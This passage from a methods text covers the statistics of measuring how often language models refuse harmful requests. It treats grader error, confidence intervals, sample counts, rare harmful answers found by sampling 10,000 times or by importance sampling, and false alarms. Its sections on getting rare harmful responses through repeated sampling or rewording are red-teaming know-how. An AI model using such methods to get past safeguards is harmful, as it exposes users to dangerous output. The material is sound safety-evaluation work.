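Suppose that m and f are both 5% and that 900 of 1,000 responses are refusals. The grader misses 45 of the 900 and wrongly counts 5 of the other 100 as refusals, so it reports 860 refusals, a rate of 86% instead of 90%. More samples would not remove this error, because it is a bias and not random variation.

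Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate R equals f / (f + m), which is 50% in the example. Refusal rates in tests of harmful requests are usually well above that, so a grader with similar error rates would make most models look less safe than they are.

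If a tester knows f and m, solving the formula for R removes the bias:

R = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

In the example, (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 gives back 0.90. In practice, the tester has to estimate f and m by comparing the grader's labels with human ones, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues consider a weak grader that correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. For a raw score of 30%, they need about 200 human-labelled examples for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

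The human-labelled examples also need to resemble those in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample can mislead if the grader makes more errors on certain types of content. For refusals, a sample of plain requests and clear replies would probably make the grader seem more accurate than it is, because graders tend to disagree on hedged replies.

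The number of false flips depends on whether a grader's errors recur across runs, as well as on its error rate. If a grader missed a random 5% of refusals in each run, it would label two refusals of the same item differently 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Zhang and colleagues' grader had error rates close to 5%, but at most 4.3% of labels changed, including any real changes. Most of its errors must therefore have recurred when the model responded to the same item again. Errors that recur in every run bias the refusal rate but produce no flips.

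## How many samples an item needs

Even with a perfect grader, the number of samples an item needs depends on the tester's aim. Suppose a model refuses an item 90% of the time. Five samples will almost certainly identify refusal as the more common label, but they probably won't show that the model sometimes answers, and they give only a rough estimate of the refusal probability p.

### Estimating the refusal probability

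A single sample has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent samples add up, so the number of refusals in n samples has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the share of refusals, and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed share and p:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

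When n is large, the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. That distance is the 95% margin, m. Solving for n gives the number of samples that a chosen margin requires:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

At p = 0.5, a margin of 0.10 takes 97 samples. A margin of 0.05 takes 385, because halving the margin quadruples the number. At p = 0.9, the same margins take 35 and 139 samples. A tester who does not know p in advance can plan for 0.5, which requires the most samples.

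Few testers can collect this many samples for every item. Taking 97 samples of each of Larsen's 876 items would require 84,972 responses for one model at one temperature, more than the whole study used for four models at four temperatures.

### Intervals for small counts

A tester with only five or ten samples can still work out which values of p are plausible. The simplest method, the *Wald interval*, puts the observed share, p̂, into the standard error:

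p̂ ± 1.96 · √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

This interval fails badly when all the labels agree. If the model refuses in all five samples, p̂ is 1 and the standard error is 0, so the interval has no width, even though five samples can't prove that the model always refuses.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It includes every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

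[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact probabilities instead of the large-sample approximation. It excludes a value of p only if, at that value, either the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one or the chance of a count at least as low is below 2.5%.

| Refusals | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.33 to 1.17 | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
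| 3 of 5 | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.55 to 0.997 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The top row shows Jordan's advertising question, which the model refused in three of four replies. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate of less than a third and with one of 95%. The Wald interval also includes impossible values above 1. With 100 samples, the three methods give nearly the same interval, at least when the refusal rate p is near 0.5.

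A 95% interval should contain an item's true refusal probability, p, in 95% of tests. With p = 0.9 and five samples, the Wald interval contains p in only 40% of tests, mainly because 59% of tests produce five refusals, which give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval contains p in 92% of tests and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 99%.

Simulations show the same pattern over a wide range of p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true values between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 data points, 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already warned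 that common textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe are misleading, and had also recommended the Wilson interval for small samples.

### Finding the majority label

Some testers only want to know whether the model refuses an item more often than not. They can take an odd number of samples and use the more common label. With three samples, this gives the right label if at least two of them have it. For an item that the model usually refuses, the probability is

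p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is 97% at p = 0.9 but only 65% at p = 0.6:

| Refusal probability | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 11 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a model refuses an item with probability 0.6, a majority vote needs 67 samples to label it a refusal 95% of the time. Running that many is rarely worthwhile, because the majority label gives little information about an item that the model still answers 40% of the time.

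### Detecting a mixed item

A tester may instead want to find *mixed* items, which the model refuses only some of the time. By the flip formula, five samples of an item with p = 0.9 all get the same label 59% of the time, so the tester usually misses the mixture. A 95% chance of seeing both labels takes 29 samples at p = 0.9 and 59 at p = 0.95, but only 6 at p = 0.5. Mixed items are therefore easiest to detect when they are evenly split, which is also when their majority label is hardest to find. An item whose samples all get the same label may still be mixed, because identical labels only limit how common the other label can be.

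Grading errors are a bigger problem for detecting mixed items than for finding the majority label, because one wrong label is enough to make a stable item look mixed. Suppose a grader mislabels a random 1% of refusals as answers. If the model always refuses an item, there is a 25% chance that at least one of 29 samples will be mislabeled. More samples make this more likely, so a tester should read the response whenever only one label differs from the rest.

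### Testing the advice to take three samples

Larsen recommends at least three samples per item for safety benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deploying a model. The advice comes from a subsampling exercise on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader. For each item, Larsen drew some of the 20 samples at random, found their most common label and compared it with the most common label of all 20. A second exercise did the same at each temperature, with the five samples taken there. The table shows how often the two labels agreed:

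| Samples drawn | All temperatures | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

For agreement above 97% at a fixed temperature, Larsen advises taking one sample with greedy decoding, three at temperature 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or 1.0. Nothing in the data supports the advice to take five, because five samples agree with themselves 100% of the time by construction, as Larsen notes, and the exercise did not try four.

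Larsen's figures for three samples also overstate accuracy, because the three are among the five they are compared with, and the majority of those five may itself be wrong. For an item with two labels and p = 0.6, the majority of three matches the majority of all five 83% of the time. But it matches the item's true majority label only 65% of the time, and the majority of all five does so only 68% of the time.

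About 68% of the items got the same label in all 20 samples, so any number of those samples agrees with the majority label. On the other 32%, a single sample agrees with the majority of the 20 about 77% of the time, three samples 85% and ten samples 93%. A prompt set with more borderline items would have lower overall agreement for the same number of samples.

Even correct majority labels can distort a refusal rate, because they don't estimate p. If a model refused each of 100 items with probability p = 0.7, its expected refusal rate would be 70%, but correct majority labels would put it at 100%.

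Three samples are a reasonable minimum for labelling a mostly stable set of items at a low temperature, but they are too few to find mixed items reliably. For an item with p = 0.9, three samples show both outcomes only 27% of the time.

### Using the other items as a guide

A tester with few samples of one item often has samples of hundreds of others. These help because the best estimate of an item's refusal probability, p, depends partly on how often the model refuses the rest of the set. If the model refuses one item in three of five samples but refuses nearly every other item almost always, the true p for that item is probably higher than 0.6, and the two answers were partly due to chance.

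The usual way to include this information is a *Beta prior*. A Beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Here it describes how p varies across items. After k refusals in n samples, the updated distribution for the item is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its average is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a + b earlier samples, of which a were refusals.

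The parameters a and b can be estimated from the test results themselves. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the values that make the observed counts across all items most probable. They advise against the simpler method of computing each item's share and fitting a curve to the shares, because it treats every share as exact. With five samples each, items that all had p = 0.9 would produce shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so they would look more varied than they are.

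Feng and colleagues tested the fit on 159 simulated items whose chance of a harmful answer averaged 9%. Ten samples per item gave much better estimates of the parameters than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000. The distribution of that chance across a whole set is therefore much easier to estimate than the chance for any one item.

If every response other than a harmful answer counts as a refusal, the refusal probabilities in their simulated set follow Beta(4, 0.4), with an average of 0.91. Suppose the model refuses a new item from this set in three of five samples. The updated distribution is Beta(7, 2.4), and its average of 7/9.4, or 0.74, lies between the item's own refusal rate of 0.60 and the set's average of 0.91. With 60 refusals in 100 samples, the estimate would be 0.61, because the prior counts as only 4.4 samples.

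The same adjustment can mislead for an unusual item. In a set like Larsen's, a prior fitted to all the items would pull the estimates for copyright requests towards those of the stable majority, even though most of the copyright requests are mixed. Fitting a separate prior to each subject would reduce this error.

Testers often use a symmetric prior to avoid choosing a typical value, but a symmetric prior is also an assumption. Beta(1, 1) treats all values of the refusal rate p as equally likely. After five refusals in five samples, it gives an estimate of 6/7, or 0.86, which implies that the model answers one time in seven, although it answered in none of the samples.

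Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, measured how much the choice of prior can matter when estimating how many of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time. With an average of five samples per prompt, switching between five symmetric priors changed the average error of that estimate by 60 prompts or more. There were too few samples to establish whether a prompt's refusal rate exceeded 95%, so the prior largely determined the estimate.

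### Sampling in stages

Most items in a typical safety test are stable, so a tester can save effort by sampling every item a few times and then resampling only some of them. Jordan used a similar two-stage screen to find mixed items. Jordan first gave each of six models 7,664 prompts once, then took four new samples of every refused item outside the clearly harmful group. The second stage took 18,072 samples, compared with the 169,512 needed to resample every item outside that group four times.

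A label counted only if both graders agreed on it. Among refused items with at least three agreed labels, the share that was mixed ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other four models between 9% and 11%. Jordan warns that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the graders disagreed most on borderline replies. The share for GPT-5.6 sol could be from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how disputed labels are counted.

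The screen also misses many mixed items, since it never returns to an item that the model answered the first time. An item has to be refused in the first stage and then get both labels in the second, which has a probability of

p · [1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴]

A screen that resamples only the items a model refused the first time has a 44% chance of finding an item that the model refuses half the time. The chance is 31% for an item refused 90% of the time, but only 3% for one refused 10% of the time. A tester interested in rare refusals of harmless requests would need to resample the answered items too.

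Selection also distorts the estimates for the selected items. The models complied with Jordan's selected items in 42.3% of the samples used for selection but in only 23.1% of new ones. Such a drop is expected, because an item with p = 0.95 enters the mixed group only if the model happens to answer it, and one answer in four samples makes its compliance look like 25% instead of 5%. Stricter scoring of disputed replies may also explain part of the drop. A tester should choose items using the first samples and estimate p from new ones.

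Fully sequential methods decide after every response what to sample next. A simple version stops sampling an item if its first three labels are identical and otherwise continues to 20 samples. This requires few samples on a stable set, but it stops after three samples 73% of the time for an item with p = 0.9, and 25% of the time even for an evenly split item.

Kher and colleagues use a more careful rule. They keep a Beta distribution for each prompt and sample from the prompt whose next label should most reduce their uncertainty about a chosen total, such as the number of prompts with p above 0.8. They tested the rule by drawing repeatedly from a store of at least 100 labelled responses per prompt. On JailbreakBench, it matched the accuracy of 50 samples per prompt with 54% to 84% fewer responses when the threshold was 0.8 or lower, but saved no responses at a threshold of 0.95.

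The threshold matters because the model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. A few refusals are enough to show that p is probably above 0.8, and the remaining samples can go to the uncertain prompts. Showing that p is above 0.95 takes dozens of refusals for each prompt, so the method saves few samples. At that threshold, it had also sampled only 26% of the prompts after 100 responses, enough to sample every prompt once. A tester who uses such a method should first set a minimum number of samples for every item.

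Stopping when an interesting result appears also biases the observed share. Suppose a model answers an item 10% of the time and a tester samples it until the first answer. The observed share of answers, which is one divided by the number of samples, will average 26%. Kher and colleagues point out that the Beta update remains valid when earlier labels decide what to sample next, whereas ordinary confidence intervals assume that the tester fixed the number of samples in advance. The Beta estimate still depends on a suitable prior.

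### Samples that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent samples. If any two samples of an item have a correlation of r, each pair adds 2r · p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of refusals. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance of the observed share is

[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)r]

The n samples are therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

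n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Twenty samples give about as much information as seven independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, and as two if it is 0.5. Each additional sample helps less, because the effective sample size (the equivalent number of independent samples) can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

If a testing program or service returns a stored answer whenever a prompt is repeated, the samples are perfectly correlated (r = 1), and any number of them is worth one. Reusing a seed has nearly the same effect. Larsen used the same five seeds at all four temperatures, so samples that share a seed may be correlated, and the 20 samples may be worth fewer than 20 independent ones. Greedy runs may also be correlated if a tester resends the same list of prompts to an otherwise idle server, because an item may then share its batch with the same requests each time.

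Identical responses do not prove that samples are dependent. Independent draws often repeat when one response is much more likely than the rest, especially when the question asks for a single short pick. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 sol's final replies to the same item under the same conditions were identical, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 mini and under 0.7% for every other model. Jordan suggests that GPT-5.6 sol's default sampling is nearly deterministic, but someone who sees only the replies could not distinguish that from stored answers.

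A better check compares samples taken close together with samples taken far apart. If the model refuses an item with probability p and two samples of it have correlation r, their labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). At p = 0.7, independent samples should differ 42% of the time. If samples sent in the same minute differ only 21% of the time, their correlation is 0.5. Using new seeds, disabling answer storage and spreading requests over several days all reduce r.

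Samples can also be correlated within groups, for example when several responses share the same reasoning. The 25 responses per prompt in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* form five such groups of five, so the effective sample size is 25/(1 + 4r), where r is the correlation within a group. The study's standard deviations imply an r of roughly 0.74 for its Llama model, so the 25 responses are equivalent to about six independent ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, they are equivalent to about five.

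A tester can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula, but the resulting interval is only approximate. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for grouped data gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small datasets.

### How many samples researchers use

One sample per item is still common. Larsen describes it as the typical method of safety benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Studies of refusal that sample repeatedly mostly take between 4 and 25:

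| Study | Samples per item |
|---|---|
| Gondil | 1 for each of three wordings |
| Jordan, first screen | 1 |
| Jordan, second screen | 4 |
| Jordan, main experiment | 10 in each condition |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | 10 |
| Howard and colleagues | 10 |
| Larsen | 20, as 5 at each of four temperatures |
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | 25, as 5 for each of five pieces of reasoning |
| Kher and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 100, and 300 for two prompts |

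Of these studies, only Kher and colleagues took enough samples to estimate any item's refusal probability p to within 0.10. Five refusals in ten samples give a Wilson interval of 0.24 to 0.76 for p. Ten samples are enough to separate items the model nearly always refuses from those it nearly always answers, but not to rank the items in between.

One sample per item can still be sensible for estimating a refusal rate over hundreds of items, because the chance errors of different items partly cancel. Wang explains that extra samples per item reduce only the within-item part of the variance, and if the total number of samples is fixed, taking more per item means testing fewer items. A single sample cannot support a claim about a particular item, such as that the model refuses it reliably.

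### Sample counts for each aim

The table gives the number of independent samples one item needs, assuming two labels and no grading errors. The counts are the same whether the probabilities are for refusing or for answering. If the samples are correlated, the effective sample size has to reach the number shown.

| Aim | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate p to within 0.10, with 95% confidence | 97 | 93 | 62 | 35 |
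| Estimate p to within 0.05, with 95% confidence | 385 | 369 | 246 | 139 |
| Find the majority label at least 95% of the time | no majority | 67 | 7 | 3 |
| See both labels at least 95% of the time | 6 | 7 | 14 | 29 |

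## Items that are refused almost every time

The sample counts above stop at a refusal probability of 0.9, but models refuse many plainly harmful requests far more consistently than that. Seeing 100 refusals in a row shows that the model rarely answers the item, but not that it never does. The *answer probability*, q, measures how often it answers, and equals 1 − p when every response counts as either a refusal or an answer.

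The model refuses n independent samples in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one answer is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Answer probability | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

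If a model answers a request with probability q = 0.001, a test of 100 samples will contain no answers about nine times in ten. But if users sent the same request a million times, they would get about 1,000 answers.

Sampling from the full vocabulary gives every token some chance, so q, the probability of an answer, is never zero, although it may be too small to matter. A top-p or top-k cut-off can exclude every token sequence that leads to an answer, which makes q exactly zero. It is impossible to tell from a run of refusals alone whether q is zero or just very small.

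### The rule of three

A run of refusals does put an upper limit on q. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a run of n refusals would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so nq is close to −ln(0.05), or 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 refusals and no answers, q is probably below 3%, and after 10,000 it is probably below 0.03%. The rule slightly overstates the bound for short runs. Ten refusals give an exact bound of 26%, not 30%. (The two-sided intervals in the previous section allow only 2.5% at each end, which would make the bound about 3.7/n.)

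Seeing no harmful responses in a test hardly helps a tester distinguish between low rates. Kaur compares rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 over 520 trials. The chance of seeing no harmful response is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Correlated samples weaken the evidence further. If 100 samples come in ten groups, and the samples within each group share their reasoning, the upper bound on the harmful-response rate could be as loose as the one from ten samples.

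The rule also works for a whole prompt set, but there it bounds the average rate of harmful responses across such requests, not the rate for any one request. Kaur calculates that if a model gave one harmless response to each of AdvBench's 520 requests, the upper bound would be 0.57%. A model that never answered 519 of them and answered the last one half the time would still give only harmless responses in half of such runs.

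Published figures do not always allow this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that produced harmful results but not the share of responses that were harmful. Rounding can also hide harmful responses. Four in 1,000 is 0% to the nearest whole percent, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the developer also gives the denominator and the rounding rule.

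### Ten thousand samples per item

Angell and colleagues tested how often rare answers turn up in practice. They took the 313 StrongREJECT requests in their plain wording and drew 10,000 responses to each from five models, at a temperature of 1.0. A language model that StrongREJECT's developers had fine-tuned as a grader scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful, so q here excludes replies that neither refuse nor help much. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

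| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 232. Part of the increase may come from temperature, because only the first column uses greedy decoding. A single sample at a temperature of 1.0 would have been a cleaner baseline.

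The second column counts a request with one harmful response in 10,000 the same as a request with 5,000. Most of the requests seem closer to the first kind. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the requests. A request with q = 0.01 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 100 samples, so most of the requests behind the 74.0% must have a lower q. Requests with no harmful response in 10,000 samples could still have a q of up to 0.0003.

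The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. In the 100-sample test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful responses to 17% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 11%. In the main test, the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. Llama apparently has more requests with a very small q, and Qwen has more with a moderate q.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses for every item is expensive, and most of them are refusals that add little information. *Importance sampling* draws from a different distribution, in which answers are common, and then corrects for the change. P(x | c) is again the tested model's probability of response x to item c, and G(x | c) is the probability under an altered model that answers more often. With h(x) equal to 1 for an answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws of the altered model is

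q̂ = (1/n) · Σ [P(xᵢ | c) / G(xᵢ | c)] · h(xᵢ)

Each response is weighted by P/G, its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the altered model. If the altered model gives a response 100 times as often as the tested model does, each occurrence counts as 1/100. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every response that the tested model can.

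Consider an item with only three possible responses:

| Response | Tested model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Answer A | 0.0008 | 0.3 | 0.00267 |
| Answer B | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The true q is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001. Suppose that 100 draws from the altered model give 50 refusals, 33 copies of answer A, and 17 copies of answer B. The refusals add nothing because h is 0 for them, so the estimate is (33 × 0.00267 + 17 × 0.001)/100, or 0.00105. With 100 ordinary samples, the estimate would usually be 0, and a single answer would make it 0.01, ten times too high. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.00012, which ordinary sampling would need about 75,000 samples to match.

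The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely gives one of the answers. If its probability of answer B were 0.0001, and refusals made up the difference, 99% of tests with 100 draws would contain no B and produce estimates near 0.0008. The other 1% would include a B with a weight of 2, which alone would add 0.02 to the estimate. The average over many tests would still be right, even though every individual estimate would be wrong.

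Real responses have countless possible wordings, so the saving is much smaller than in the toy example. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. They checked the estimates against their 10,000 ordinary samples, which are imprecise for rare answers. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval for q from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Their item-by-item comparison also left out requests with no harmful response in 10,000 samples, where testers would most need the method. For one request, they estimate Phi-4's q at 5 in a trillion. Confirming a rate that low by ordinary sampling would take about 600 billion refusals in a row.

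A later comparison gave less favourable results. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples, in three StrongREJECT categories. They also tested their own method, which draws only from the original model. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Category | 10,000 ordinary samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
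|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The importance-sampling averages are off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the weighted-ensemble averages by 14%, 16% and 26%. But these responses are not very rare, and five runs of 1,024 ordinary samples would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. The comparison therefore does not show that either method beats ordinary sampling at these rates.

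A weighted ensemble pauses generation partway through and groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare outcome. It then copies the promising ones and divides each one's weight among its copies. For example, each of 100 partial responses would have a weight of 0.01. If one looked promising and was copied 50 times, each copy would have a weight of 0.0002. If five of those copies and no other responses ended in an answer, the estimated answer rate would be 0.001. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In a test on a small story-writing model, where the rare outcome occurred about once in 80,000 responses, the method was 0.18 to 2.16 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, depending on the grouping.

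Because all the text comes from the tested model, a tester can also relabel it under a broader rule, such as one that includes partial answers. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of the rare outcome after sampling, importance sampling's estimate was 58% off at the broadest definition, while most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2%. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so testers of commercial services usually have to rely on ordinary samples.

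### Extrapolating from 100 samples to 1,000

Feng and colleagues save samples with a different method, called SABER. It uses n samples to predict what share of a set's items would get at least one harmful response in a larger number of samples, N. They fit a Beta distribution to the counts across items, as in the previous section, but here it describes q instead of p, so the parameter a corresponds to the harmful responses.

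For a given item, the chance of no harmful response in N samples is (1 − q)^N. Averaged over a Beta distribution, this chance shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a) when N is large. If S_n is the share of items with at least one harmful response in n samples, the prediction is therefore

S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − S_n) · (n/N)^a

Suppose that 60% of items get a harmful response within 100 samples and that a = 0.4. By 1,000 samples, the share without one should fall from 40% to 40% × 0.1^0.4, or 16%, so the predicted share with one is 84%. A smaller a means that more items have a q close to zero, so the share with a harmful response rises more slowly.

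Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench items, in 12 combinations of model, grader and way of varying the prompt. They stored 10,000 responses per item, drew 100 of them and predicted the share of items that would produce at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points and its largest was 6.05. Its prediction was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in 2. A simpler method, which treats the observed share of harmful responses to each item as its true q, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assigns q = 0 to every item with no harmful response in 100 samples, although by the rule of three q could be as high as 3%.

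The method assumes that a Beta distribution fits the items, and the distribution passed Feng and colleagues' test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. A Beta distribution has no group of items with q exactly zero, so the formula approaches 100% as N grows, whatever the data. This limit is therefore not evidence that a model would eventually answer everything, and a prediction for a million samples would be much less reliable than one for 1,000. The prompt also varied between attempts in these tests, so each q is an average over many versions of a request. The results do not show how well the method works for repeated samples of one fixed item.

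Angell and colleagues extrapolate to new wordings instead of more samples of the same ones. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, and found that ordinary rewording could change the estimated q by several orders of magnitude. If a share F of all wordings has a q below some threshold, the chance that at least one of k new wordings has a q at or above it is 1 − F^k. With F = 99% and k = 100, that is 63%. Predictions from 30% of the wordings agreed well with results from the other 70%. The wordings appear to have been split at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both parts, so predictions for new requests could be worse.

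### False alarms over many samples

All these methods estimate how often the grader labels a response harmful, which is not the same as how often the model gives a harmful response. In Feng and colleagues' tests, switching graders changed the measured share at 1,000 samples by 4.1 points on average and by up to 9.6, more than SABER's average error.

A grader that mislabels 1 in 10,000 refusals as harmful would be excellent for most purposes. But with 10,000 samples per item, by the same formula as for rare answers, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the items that the model always refuses. That is close to the share of requests with a harmful response that Angell and colleagues report for Qwen 2.5 7B.

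They acknowledge that language-model graders make mistakes, but report neither a false-alarm rate nor a manual check of the responses labelled harmful. Their results for Olmo 3 7B provide a partial check. If all of that model's harmful labels were false alarms, and false alarms were independent and equally likely for every request, the false-alarm rate f would be about 1 in 50,000. At the same rate, false alarms could explain only a small part of the 74.0% of requests for which Llama 3.1 8B gave a response labelled harmful, and about 68% of requests would still have a response that was actually harmful.

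That argument fails if the grader makes more mistakes on Llama's refusals than on Olmo's, which is possible. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that the same grader had scored above 0.5, which is equivalent to Angell and colleagues' cut-off, and judged a substantial share of them harmless. Most of the responses came from prompts designed to get around a model's training, so the share may differ for plain requests. The study also found that graders' reliability varied with the model and the subject.

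False alarms also tend to follow a pattern. In a human check of 500 labels for audio models, *SARSteer* (2025) found 43 false alarms and 3 missed harmful responses. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous. Items that often lead to such explanations would have most of the false alarms. If an average rate of 1 in 10,000 came entirely from a tenth of the items, nearly all of those items would have a false alarm after 10,000 samples each, and the rest would have none.

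An October 2026 study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared automatic counts with a manual one. It drew 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests, at a temperature of 0.8, and counted the requests with at least one harmful response:

| How the responses were judged | Requests counted |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 50 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 40 |
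| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 25 |
| Manual review | about 21 |

The phrase search counted every request, partly because it accepts incoherent text. The manual figure is one author's informal estimate. It still suggests that repeated sampling finds real harmful responses, since none of the three automatic methods counted any of the 50 requests when the model responded only once.

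Qwen3 and the manual review differ by only four requests, but the gap would matter more with more samples per request. If Qwen3's 25 requests include all 21 from the manual review, then 4 of the other 29 had a false alarm within 100 samples. That implies a false alarm rate f of about 0.15% per sample, at which practically every request would have a false alarm after 10,000 samples.

False alarms also affect importance sampling, and a single one can distort its estimate more than it would in ordinary sampling. In the toy example, a refusal has a weight of 1.998, so one mislabelled refusal in 100 draws adds 0.02 to an estimate that should be 0.001, compared with 0.01 in ordinary sampling.

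Missed answers distort the estimate of q much less than false alarms do. A grader that misses 5% of answers lowers the estimate by only 5%, whereas a false-alarm rate equal to q roughly doubles it, so about half of the responses labelled harmful are really refusals. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem in an educational product, where real failures had become so rare that a 1% false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than there were real failures.

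As with mixed items, the most direct remedy is to read the few responses that the grader labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several such responses per request instead of one. A small random check of the grader is not enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also samples each prompt repeatedly, reports a manual review of 100 graded outputs. By the rule of three, even 100 refusals with no false alarms would only show that f is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to check about 30,000 refusals and find no false alarms.

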